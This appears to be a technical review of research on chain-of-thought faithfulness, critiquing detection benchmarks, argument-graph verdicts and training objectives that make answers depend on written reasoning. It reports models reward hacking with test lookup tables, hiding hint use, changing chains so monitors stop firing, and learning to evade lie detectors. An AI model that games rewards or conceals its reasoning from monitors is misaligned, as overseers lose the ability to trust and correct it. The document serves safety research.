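If each step is paired with itself and all steps have equal weight, each π_ii is 1/3. Every squared difference is then multiplied by 1/3 × 1/3, so the structural term is 2/9. No other pairing gives a lower value. With α at 1/2 and identical content, the whole distance is 1/9. Precision and recall would both be 1/2. The structural term also depends on how many steps the text has, and the same two disagreements among ten steps would give 2/100.

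Choosing the pairing freely can hide mistakes. If step 3 depends only on step 1 in the text but only on step 2 internally, pairing the text's step 1 with the internal step 2, and vice versa, reduces the structural term to zero. Only the content term penalizes this pairing. Checking an argument doesn't require searching for a pairing, because the researcher already knows which circuit belongs to which sentence.

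CIE-Scorer cannot produce the internal graph in the table because its rule always links consecutive sentences. In a three-sentence text with λ at 0.5, the edge 2 → 3 always has weight 1 after scaling, and the edge 1 → 3 has weight at most 1/3. If each sentence is paired with itself, the structural term is at most 2/81, a ninth of the value above. Similarity can have more effect in longer texts.

### Results and missing comparisons

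Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on chains of thought from *FaithCoT-Bench*, all written by Llama 3.1 8B. LogicQA contains logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, and TruthfulQA contains factual questions that invite common misconceptions. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Method | LogicQA accuracy | LogicQA F1 | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
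| CIE-Scorer | 69.0 | 60.8 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| CRV | out of memory | out of memory | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Language model as judge | 52.9 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 67.3 |
| Adding mistakes | 57.5 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 60.7 |
| Removing steps | 51.7 | 27.6 | 36.7 | 50.4 |
| Random guessing | 42.0 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 42.7 |

Two other question sets covered algebra (AQuA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio). The main results table gives an accuracy of 78.0 and an F1 of 79.7 for HLE-Bio, but the table of variants gives the same figures for AQuA, so it is unclear which set they belong to.

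Shen and colleagues' comparison leaves out a strong competitor, Faithful-Judge, a language-model judge that assesses the whole chain for faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* tested it alongside Step-Judge, which checks individual steps for errors. The judge in Shen and colleagues' table is called BiGGen, but its F1 scores are identical to Step-Judge's on all four sets. On LogicQA, Faithful-Judge had an accuracy of 73.6 and an F1 of 77.7, well above CIE-Scorer's F1 of 60.8, even though it was given only the text. On TruthfulQA, its F1 was 69.7, slightly below CIE-Scorer's.

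The benchmark's samples are also small, with only 100 LogicQA questions, so an accuracy of 69% on LogicQA has a standard error of at least 4.6 points. The difference in accuracy between CIE-Scorer and Faithful-Judge could be due to chance, but a 17-point difference in F1 is harder to explain that way. In any case, the claim that CIE-Scorer is the best available method doesn't hold on LogicQA.

### What CIE-Scorer compares

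CIE-Scorer's external graph represents sentences using the model's own internal states at layer 15, and nobody identifies premises or conclusions in the text. CIE-Scorer therefore compares two summaries of the network's activity as it processes the same text, and the external graph, despite its name, isn't a graph of the written argument.

Neither graph measures whether one sentence influenced another, because each circuit includes only sources within its own sentence, and the edges between sentences come from order and similarity. In the bridge argument, a sentence that repeated the total would probably have a strong link to the first statement of the total, whether or not the model used either statement. The engineer's remark would have no node, because it is in the prompt.

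Training creates a further problem. Shen and colleagues adjust the networks that produce the representations by minimising, for each labelled chain with distance s, the loss

(1 − y) × s + y × max(0, m − s)

The label y is 0 for chains that people judged faithful and 1 for those they judged unfaithful. The loss pulls the two graphs together for faithful chains and pushes them at least m apart for unfaithful ones. The method is therefore trained to produce a larger distance for unfaithful chains, so that distance is not an independent finding about the model.

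One result goes beyond the training labels, which don't distinguish kinds of unfaithfulness. Reasoning that readers judged to be an after-the-fact justification correlated mainly with differences in content (0.58, versus 0.22 for structure), while reasoning with gaps or broken logic correlated mainly with differences in structure (0.61, versus 0.24 for content). Shen and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of mismatch between text and computation. But an abrupt jump in a text could also change how similar its sentences are, and therefore the edges, without being evidence of what the model relied on.

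Shen and colleagues tested simpler variants, one of which removed the network that encodes the circuits and lowered accuracy on LogicQA from 69.0 to 60.0. A more informative control would be an ordinary classifier trained on the layer-15 states alone, with the same labels. If that classifier performed as well as the full method, the circuits would be adding nothing.

### Labels from people reading the text

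The meaning of all these scores depends on the labels. *FaithCoT-Bench* contains 1,183 chains of thought from four models. Two experts in language-model reasoning judged whether each chain was faithful by reading the question, chain and answer. They had no information about the model's internal states or the effects of changing a step.

The experts looked for eight signs. Four suggest an after-the-fact justification, such as explaining only the chosen option or expressing confidence without support. The other four suggest a broken chain, such as an unexplained reversal or a skipped step, which was the most common sign. The experts first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa values (another measure that corrects for chance) between 0.81 and 0.97. Because the experts had discussed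 the cases by then, these values don't measure how often independent readers would agree.

One example question is about what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model writes that it comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, that English kept this meaning, and that the word therefore didn't stand for any phrase. It chooses the correct option. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. A reversal is hard to find in those steps, and even a real one would be a flaw in the argument and wouldn't show that the model had reached its answer in some other way.

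A smooth justification would cause the opposite mistake. If a model worked backwards from a supplied answer but wrote an orderly calculation, readers would see no sign of this in the text. Careful reading may not be enough to catch it, since participants in Levy and colleagues' study barely beat chance at spotting real dependencies.

The labels also partly depend on whether the answer is correct. Chains with wrong answers were labelled unfaithful 52% of the time, compared with 23% for chains with right answers. A detector that ignored the reasoning and labelled a chain unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong would have an accuracy of 68% and an F1 of 0.52 over the whole collection.

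This casts doubt on the benchmark's conclusions about methods. Faithful-Judge did well, but its instructions describe the same two categories the experts used, after-the-fact justification and abrupt jumps. Tests that change the text often did badly, and *FaithCoT-Bench* concludes that they work only when they alter steps the answer depends on. But if removing a step leaves the answer unchanged, that is at least some evidence about the model, whereas the label is a reader's impression. When the two disagree, the benchmark can't establish which is wrong. The paper leaves for future work whether the visible signs match the model's actual decision process.

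High accuracy for CIE-Scorer therefore means that it agrees with two readers. The internal evidence may help predict their judgments, but that wouldn't establish that the evidence identifies reasoning the model didn't use.

Researchers could get better labels by creating the hidden influence themselves. Like Macar and colleagues, they could add a hint to the question and keep the chains that don't mention the hint even though it changed the answer. Those chains omit a known cause, even if they look convincing. Puzzles about invented names could supply examples where the answer can be shown to depend on the written steps. A detector trained on readers' labels should rate the chains that omit the hint as less faithful than the puzzle examples, though this would test only the kinds of influence that researchers had thought to plant.

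## Making the answer depend on the written steps

A developer can try to prevent a mismatch, rather than look for one afterwards, by making the answer depend on the written argument. The strictest method calculates the final decision from the argument graph instead of leaving it to the language model. Other methods let the model decide but train it to use what it writes.

### Verdicts calculated from an argument graph

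Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system that calculates whether a claim is true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and can add arguments for and against those. It then gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD combines the scores into a final strength for the claim, and the system labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

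The formula first combines the arguments on each side. If their strengths are v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

Let b be the claim's base score, S the combined strength of its supporters and T the combined strength of its attackers. The claim's final strength is

b + (1 − b)(S − T) if S is at least T

b − b(T − S) if T is greater than S

For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the model scored its supporting argument at 0.85 and its attacking argument at 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, so the verdict is "true". Suppose a historian then adds an argument that attacks the supporting one with a strength of 0.4. The supporting argument falls to 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.51. The attacking argument is now stronger, so the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.405 and the verdict becomes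 "false".

This design guarantees that the verdict follows from the graph, so a stray remark in the prompt can change it only by changing an argument or a score. Anyone can repeat the calculation. Freedman and colleagues also prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength. In one of their examples, lowering the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected a wrong verdict. The proof allows for arguments that make no difference. For example, if one supporter already has a strength of 1, S is 1 regardless of the others' strengths.

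The guarantee doesn't cover how the model produces the arguments and scores. The model could fill in the graph to suit a verdict it had already reached, as it could in the tests by Somov and colleagues in which a program applied the rule. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the scoring prompt tells the model to consider both whether an argument is true and how well it supports the claim. A true but irrelevant premise could therefore score the same as a relevant but doubtful one. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes graphs that also have a weight on each link, which would let a system score an inference separately from its premise.

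Another gap is that the graph contains no reasons for the model's base score for the claim itself. Freedman and colleagues report a final strength of 0.75 for the Kepler claim, which implies that the model had given the claim about 0.71 before the formula counted any arguments. In their tests over 22 combinations of model and question set, with one argument on each side, average accuracy was 61.0% when the claim started at 0.5 and 66.7% when the model scored it. Asking the model how confident it was in the claim gave 66.4%. The more accurate version therefore seems to get its advantage from the model's own opinion of the claim.

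Later work has focused on improving the scores. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compares ways of estimating them, and *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains both the model that writes the arguments and the one that scores them. Better scores could make the verdicts more accurate, but they wouldn't show why the model wrote those arguments.

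### Three measures of information flow

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the decision to the model and examine how information reaches it. They divide each response into the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, as the engineer's remark did in the bridge example. They set three requirements:

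- **Sufficiency.** The chain determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness.** Once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- **Necessity.** Changing the chain changes the answer.

They estimate sufficiency with a separate model, to find out whether the chain is informative to an outside reader. For the other two requirements, they block the answer's attention to the prompt or to the chain and measure how far the answer's probabilities shift:

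KL-DE = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

A complete chain should have a low KL-DE, because the answer no longer needs the prompt. A necessary chain should have a high KL-Nec. Two alternative measures use gradients. Let g_t be the sensitivity of the model's loss on the answer to a tiny change in the representation of token t. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity, and Grad-Nec is the chain's share:

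Grad-DE = Σ g_t over the prompt / Σ g_t over all tokens

Grad-Nec = Σ g_t over the chain / Σ g_t over all tokens

To test the measures, Jia and colleagues gave two models difficult science questions with hints and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint. They found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency measure and both gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec ranked the two models in the wrong order, by a statistically significant margin.

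Overdetermination could explain the reversal. The hint in the prompt already supplies the answer, so a model may give the same answer when it can't attend to its chain, even if it used the chain in the original run. KL-Nec would then be low for a chain that openly discusses the hint. The successful measures passed an easy test, though, because with only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would be right half the time.

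When a model was nearly certain of its answer, KL-DE varied erratically with the small uncertainty that remained, so the researchers rely mainly on the gradient measures. Those add up sensitivity over tokens, so a longer chain may get a larger share simply because it has more tokens. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are also shares of the same total, so one tends to fall when the other rises, and their agreement provides little more evidence than either result alone.

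The hint can also reach the answer indirectly when attention to the prompt is blocked. The model has read the prompt by the time it writes the chain, so its internal states at the chain's words can carry the hint even if the words don't mention it. KL-DE could then be low for a chain that omits the hint.

### Limiting what the model learns from the prompt

Jia and colleagues then tried to close the shortcut during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several responses to each problem, a checker scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. The researchers left the responses and scores alone and tried four changes to the update:

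| Change | What it does during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | Stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | Leaves the computation unchanged but blocks learning through those connections |
| CoT Gradient | Lets only the chain's tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters |
| FACT | Disturbs the prompt's representation in a harmful direction and trains the model to withstand it |

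The model can still attend to the whole prompt whenever it writes a response. The changes only make the update less likely to strengthen the shortcut.

**Hinted arithmetic.** Gemma 3 1B solved problems that came with a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its chains rarely contained the guessed number. All four changes made the number appear much more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong. These appearances measure disclosure only loosely, because a chain that works out the right answer will contain the guessed number whenever the guess is right. In a second test, which gives better evidence, the researchers altered the number in either the prompt or the chain and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, altering the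 prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, altering the chain had about as large an effect as altering the prompt, or a larger one.

**Code repair.** Gemma 3 4B was trained to fix faulty programs and rewarded for passing visible tests. It learned to write lookup tables that return the expected output for each visible test. None of the four changes stopped this. Nearly all solutions passed the visible tests, but the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary training, or with the gradient mask, the reasoning almost never revealed the lookup table. It did so much more often with the other three changes, most consistently with CoT Gradient. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern.

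**Competition mathematics.** The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. Ordinary training and CoT Gradient produced similar accuracy, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. But when the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, its chain of thought showed at least an implicit sign of the hint about 90% of the time. With ordinary training, such signs became rarer as training went on.

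CoT Gradient therefore made shortcuts easier to see but mostly didn't remove them. That would help an overseer, who could reject a program after finding a lookup table in the reasoning. But in the example Jia and colleagues print, the table appears in the chain only as a "corrected version" of the program, with no argument for it. A chain that contains a draft of the answer can be sufficient, complete and necessary even if it includes no reasons for that answer.

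### Five training objectives

Other researchers have trained models to pass more specific tests. *LIFT* favours responses in which replacing a step makes the original answer less likely. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) delete a random step and reward the model if its answer changes. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reorder the steps and give more reward the less likely the original answer becomes. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a chain of thought that helps another model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Liu and colleagues train each step to be predictable from its stated premises.

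| Method | Models | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a step | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B | Fall in the answer's log-probability on school mathematics: 1.33, compared with 0.58 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Deleting a step | A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model | Average training reward: −0.13, compared with −0.34 |
| Reordering steps | Gemma 3 4B and 12B | Accuracy on new kinds of puzzle: 46.8%, compared with 41.8% (4B) |
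| Predicting other answers | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 up to 235B | Detection of planted cues: up about 35 points |
| Using stated premises | Qwen3-4B, among others | Unfaithfulness on MATH: 19.66%, compared with 19.77% |

The results are not comparable with one another, because nearly every study used its own measure of success.

### Replacing or deleting a step

*LIFT* replaces a written step with an unrelated fact from the same subject area, rewritten in the style of the original, and lets the model continue. The model then trains on its continuation if the original answer became sufficiently less likely. *LIFT* also adds the correct answer to the highest-scoring examples. After training, replacing a step made Qwen3-8B's original answer on school mathematics about 3.8 times less likely, compared with 1.8 times for the comparison model.

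That comparison model had been fine-tuned on final answers alone, which may have reduced its reliance on written steps, so the gain over the original model could be smaller. The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B scored 41% on school mathematics, compared with 50% for its comparison model, and the error margins don't overlap.

Basu and Chakraborty first measured dependence in 16 models. They deleted one sentence at a time and asked for the answer again, and called the share of deletions that changed it "necessity". They also showed the model each sentence alone, and called the share that restored the original answer "sufficiency". Their overall score is

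necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Most general-purpose models had a necessity close to zero, but OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88.3% when judging whether reviews were positive or negative. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The figure is hard to believe, because o4-mini was still given the review and had only two options. When given the review and one sentence of its reasoning, it matched its original answer just 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would match about half the time. Many of its outputs were probably missing or in a format that the answer-reading program couldn't recognise.

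The low scores are uncertain too, because they may come from answers with several sufficient reasons. Two are enough to make necessity zero. If a lorry is too heavy for a bridge that is also closed, either reason can be removed and the other still shows that the lorry can't cross. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation, arguing that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, necessity is at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But an upper limit on necessity doesn't imply a minimum number of routes.

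Their training experiment used only 200 problems, and they did not measure necessity afterwards. In one version, they added a constraint to stop the answer's dependence on its steps from falling too far. They measured dependence as the KL divergence between the answer's probabilities with and without a step, and required it to stay above −0.05. KL divergence can't be negative, so the constraint could never have an effect. The measured divergence was 0.0000035, which suggests deleting a step still made almost no difference to the answer.

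### The objection to inserted errors

Yu and colleagues argue that rewards based on damaged text can train the wrong behavior. If a model gets more reward when an inserted error changes its answer, it loses reward whenever it corrects the error. If it gets more reward when cutting its chain short changes the answer, it can increase its reward by writing a chain so uninformative that its answers are close to guesses.

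They trained Gemma 3 4B with such rewards, always in addition to a reward for correct answers. With the inserted-error reward, 12% of chains contained self-correction, compared with 18% when the model was rewarded only for correct answers. In a number puzzle, 31% of steps tried out a calculation, compared with 80%. Two rewards based on cutting chains short reduced their average length from 1,890 tokens to 350 and 316. Only 27% and 30% of those chains explicitly derived the final answer.

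The objection probably also applies to *LIFT*, although Yu and colleagues didn't test it. *LIFT* discards low-scoring examples because the model has typically ignored the inserted fact or corrected itself in them. The model therefore trains mainly on cases in which an irrelevant fact misled it.

Yu and colleagues propose to keep every step and change only the order. Their score is

F = ℓ(original order) − average of ℓ(shuffled orders)

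where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, given the question and the chain. They use two shuffled versions of each chain, rank the correct responses to a question by F, and give a higher reward to those near the top.

To support this score, they inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different places in a chain. The score based on cutting the chain ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the inserted-error score from 0.36 to 0.54, and their own from 0.07 to 0.12. But their score uses different units, and relative to its size it varied slightly more than the inserted-error score. Some of its stability also comes from how it is calculated, because the shuffled versions contain the same sentences wherever the revealing sentence started.

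The score has three weaknesses as a measure of dependence. It comes from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it doesn't test whether the trained model uses its own steps. It can also miss real dependence, because the facts about the lorry and the bridge support the same conclusion in any order, and a model that needed all of them might still score close to zero. Finally, shuffling usually moves the last line, which often states the answer, away from the end, so a fall in probability may mean only that the model had been copying its last line. Shuffling everything except the last line would help rule this out.

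A better version could use the written argument graph to compare orders that keep every step after its premises with orders that put a conclusion before its premises. If only the second kind made the answer less likely, the model would be responding to the argument's structure, not just to a familiar order.

Reordering had mixed results. On 500 puzzles of kinds the model hadn't trained on, it raised accuracy from 41.8% to 46.8%, but on 2,500 puzzles the difference was only 1.3 points. In its chain, the model acknowledged 34.0% of the hints it followed, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training and 20.2% before any training. But its sycophancy rate, averaged over the same four types of hint, was 21.8%, compared with 13.9% after ordinary training. If that rate measures how often the model followed a hint, it followed one without acknowledging it in about 14% of cases, up from about 11%. It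 also refused unanswerable questions less often. Yu and colleagues suggest that these drawbacks may be inherent in making answers depend more on what the model writes.

Acknowledging a hint doesn't make the argument valid either. In one example, the reordering-trained model correctly calculated the probability of two heads in six coin flips as 0.234375. It then wrote that the question's metadata gave 0.24609375 and answered with that number. The model trained with inserted errors wrote the correct multiplication but gave the metadata's number as the result, without mentioning the metadata.

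### Training a model to disclose its influences

Hase and Potts train a model to state influences that its written reasoning leaves out. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and have the model answer with and without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought written with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state the cue's influence, and the researchers train it to prefer the rewritten version. They also penalise the model for claiming an influence the cue didn't have.

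On one set of logic questions, the simulator detected 87% of influential cues after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Detection also improved for cues left out of training. In one example, a user asked whether eating a husband's last doughnut was morally unacceptable and said the answer was probably no. After training, gpt-oss-120b argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and answered no.

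In the bridge example, this training would add the missing arrow from the engineer's remark to the answer. It rewards a model for disclosing the remark's influence but not for resisting it, and Hase and Potts say a trained model may still defer to cues. It also rewards text that helps the simulator predict correctly, even if the answer doesn't depend on the written steps.

The gains were much smaller for changes other than planted cues. When another model altered the questions more freely, for example by asking for the least instead of the most, prediction improved by only about 2 points. In two of the four main question sets, the improvement came from more predictable answers, not more informative chains. Training also raised the detection score, which combines recall with avoidance of false alarms, only from 53% to 57% for cues against an answer, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour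 of one.

### Training each step on its stated premises

Liu and colleagues come closest to training on the argument graph itself. They have a model solve problems, keep the correct solutions and extract each step's premises. Ordinary fine-tuning makes each step more probable given everything before it. Their version also makes it more probable given only the problem and its stated premises:

(1 − α) log p(step given all earlier steps) + α log p(step given its stated premises)

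The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the premises count. Using a small α is approximately the same as adding a penalty for information from outside the stated support, which the unfaithfulness score measures.

The measured effect was small. On MATH, Qwen3-4B's average unfaithfulness was 0.11 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and on Omni-MATH-2 it was 0.27 points lower. Both differences were well within the standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7. Removing steps with no path to the answer before training increased the reductions to 1.5 and 1.25 points without lowering accuracy. But ordinary fine-tuning had raised unfaithfulness on MATH from 17.3% to 19.8%, so even the model trained with those steps removed, at 18.3%, was less faithful by this measure than the original model.

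A step can also be predictable from its premises without the model using them. To check a stated inference, researchers would need to change a premise and see whether the stated conclusion changes as the argument implies and whether steps that don't depend on the premise stay the same. None of these training studies ran that test on every stated inference. Most of them make the answer depend on the whole chain or on single steps, so a model could pass even if it used its steps differently from how it said it did. In the bridge argument, for example, an answer could depend on both the total and the limit without depending on whether the total exceeds the limit.

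## When the check becomes a training target

A developer who can measure the mismatch between a written argument and its internal dependencies may want to train it away. The simplest method subtracts the mismatch score from the model's reward:

reward = task reward − λ × mismatch score

λ sets the size of the penalty. A reward based on text alone can't do what this penalty does, so one attempt described in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the reward model information about causes inside the network. But training can lower the score in ways that leave the problem in place.

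### Three ways the score can fall

In the bridge example, F1 was 3/4. If the mismatch score is 1 − F1, a correct answer earns 1 and λ is 0.4, the original response earns 1 − 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.9. Training could raise this to 1 in three ways:

- **The computation comes to follow the text.** The model starts to use the total and stops relying on the engineer's remark.
- **The text comes to report the computation.** The model still relies on the remark, but now gives it as a reason. It still states the total but doesn't present it as a reason for the answer.
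- **The score stops tracking either.** The model computes and writes as before, but the measurement no longer registers the difference.

| | True mismatch | Measured mismatch | Reward | Answer for a 14-tonne load | Answer the text implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Computation follows text | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Text reports computation | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
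| Score stops tracking | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

The reward is the same in the last three rows, so it does not push training toward any one of them. An overseer would be misled only in the last row. When the text describes the computation, the argument also becomes visibly weaker, because it now relies on an opinion, which a judge can object to.

Debate adds pressure because a debater earns reward by persuading the judge. Suppose its task reward is its chance of winning, which is 80% with the original argument and 50% with one that openly relies on the engineer's opinion. With λ at 0.4, the original argument earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the candid one earns 0.5. The candid argument earns more than the original only if λ is above 1.2. Even then, the other two changes earn more, at 0.8.

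When a debater is assigned a side, its answer depends on that assignment whatever it writes, so training can't make its computation match an argument that leaves the assignment out. The developer could exempt this dependency from the score, since the judge already knows the sides were assigned. An obfuscated argument could still get a perfect score.

### Monitors that read the text

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when a monitor found signs in its chain of thought that it planned to exploit its reward. The chains changed so that they no longer triggered the monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) for the claim that this happens when the reward for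 the chain conflicts with the reward for the output. The debate example has this conflict because disclosing the engineer's influence lowers the debater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Disclosure would not lower that chance if the candid argument persuaded the judge equally well.

Yan and Hewitt's own experiments show that text monitors can fail even when nobody penalises the text. They trained three models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the model earned reward for exceeding it. In another, the model had to score two answers that people liked equally, and it earned more by favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it earned reward for programs that passed only some of the tests. After training, the models violated the instructions 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the intended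 reward. A monitor that read the instructions and the chain, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the violations.

This matters for graph comparisons because the reward had created an influence that didn't appear as a step in the text or, in the word-limit task, in the prompt. The model had acquired a habit of writing at length. No sentence stated that habit, so a test that deletes or edits sentences would have nothing to change, and a comparison of the two graphs would probably miss it.

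Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy in which a language model guessed what the reward favoured from training responses and their rewards. They added the guess to the prompts and trained on the revised prompts. Detection scores rose by 24 or 42 points on average, depending on the measure. The chains of thought now included explicit statements of the rewarded behaviour, which brought them closer to what drove the output, but the reward still favoured that behaviour.

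A higher detection score can be misleading. Suppose a hint raises the rate of a particular wrong answer from 40% to 80%, and a monitor flags half of the wrong answers given with the hint. It may have caught every answer that the hint caused, or none of them, because up to half would have been wrong anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, derive the general limits. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the outcome with and without the hint, F the share of outcomes flagged, and R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. Then the share of hint-caused outcomes that the monitor detects lies between

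(F + R − 1)/R and F/R

with both limits kept between 0 and 1. In the example, F and R are both 1/2, so the limits are 0 and 1.

Fu and colleagues used three methods to train models to describe how added information affected their answers. Both the upper-limit and lower-limit scores generally improved. But in one test of Qwen3.5-4B on logic questions, the upper-limit score rose by 12.45 points while the lower-limit score fell by 6.22, so a developer who saw only the upper-limit score would have reported a clear success.

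### Rewards for depending on the chain

Other rewards measure how much the answer depends on the written steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a chain after each of its T tokens and compare the probability of the model's answer at that point, p_k, with its probability after the full chain, p_T:

importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

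JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. A second score, sufficiency, is 1 if another model gives the same answer with or without the question when it is given the chain.

When Basu and Chakraborty rewarded only correct answers, importance fell on 19 of 40 puzzle types and sufficiency on 17. They cite a similar result from other researchers, in which ordinary reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Adding either importance or sufficiency to the reward generally raised both, with little change in accuracy. The gain in sufficiency remained when Basu and Chakraborty removed restatements of the question from the chain, so it didn't come simply from copying the question.

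The *CRoS* study by Yu and colleagues, which trained Gemma 3 4B on reordered steps, used the same importance score as a competing reward and found that it did harm. The table gives percentages:

| Added to the reward for correct answers | Accuracy, trained kinds of puzzle | Accuracy, new kinds | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5 | 41.8 | 18.8 |
| Importance | 32.5 | 34.2 | 10.7 |
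| Sufficiency | 31.0 | 43.8 | 13.3 |
| Reordering | 34.5 | 46.8 | 34.0 |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With the importance reward, accuracy on the trained kinds of puzzle fell by 2 points, or 4 puzzles out of 200, which is close to the first study's finding that accuracy held. The larger losses were on new puzzles and in acknowledging hints, whereas the first study measured accuracy on the tasks used in training. The models also differed, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a developer who looked only at the rewarded score and accuracy on familiar tasks could have missed the larger losses.

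### Detectors that read internal states

Cundy and Gleave studied a lie detector based on a model's internal states. Each of their 65,000 examples contained some facts and a question for the model, plus a truthful reply and one that contradicted the facts. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples to recognise the deceptive replies, then used it to help label the rest. A truthful reply scored 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. These values represent raters who prefer a lie if they don't notice it.

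If a model's lies were no more or less detectable than average, and the detector caught a share t of them, the average reward for lying would be

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is below 1 when t is above 1/3, so if a detector catches 40% of lies, honesty should earn more reward than lying. But with reinforcement learning on the model's own replies, detectors that caught less than about 70–75% of lies produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. The calculation fails because training reinforces whatever earned reward, so the lies that a detector misses become more common.

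| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Preference training on fixed replies | about 80% | 15% |

Cundy and Gleave identify three conditions that favoured honesty. The first is an accurate detector, preferably one that catches over 90% of lies. The second is training on a fixed set of replies, which gives the model less opportunity to discover what the detector misses. The third is a strong penalty for drifting from a trusted reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, increasing this penalty reduced lying towards zero. However, catching 91% of lies instead of 68% meant flagging about 1% of truthful replies instead of 0.1%.

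*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained directly on probe readings. When the probes for harmful content stayed fixed, the training loss fell to zero but the models kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers refitted the probes after each update, harmfulness fell. Training on refitted honesty probes left Qwen3-14B's general abilities intact and raised its score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with the best design.

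The researchers then fitted new probes from scratch to test whether dishonesty was still detectable. These had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. This is encouraging, but the main test used labelled text similar to the text used for fitting. It shows that probes can still detect dishonesty in such text, which is weaker evidence that they would catch the dishonest answers the trained model still gives. Longer training could also produce a different result, because repeated refitting puts pressure on any signal a simple probe can detect, not just the signal one fixed probe uses. Good probe scores also didn't guarantee good responses, as the models trained on harmfulness probes almost never refused a request outright and many of their replies were disrupted text.

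Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a probe that detects reasoning steps written after the model could already have given the right answer. A response earned no reward if its average probe reading was too high. On programming problems, the share of responses the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's readings, judged 73% of the responses faithful, up from 49%.

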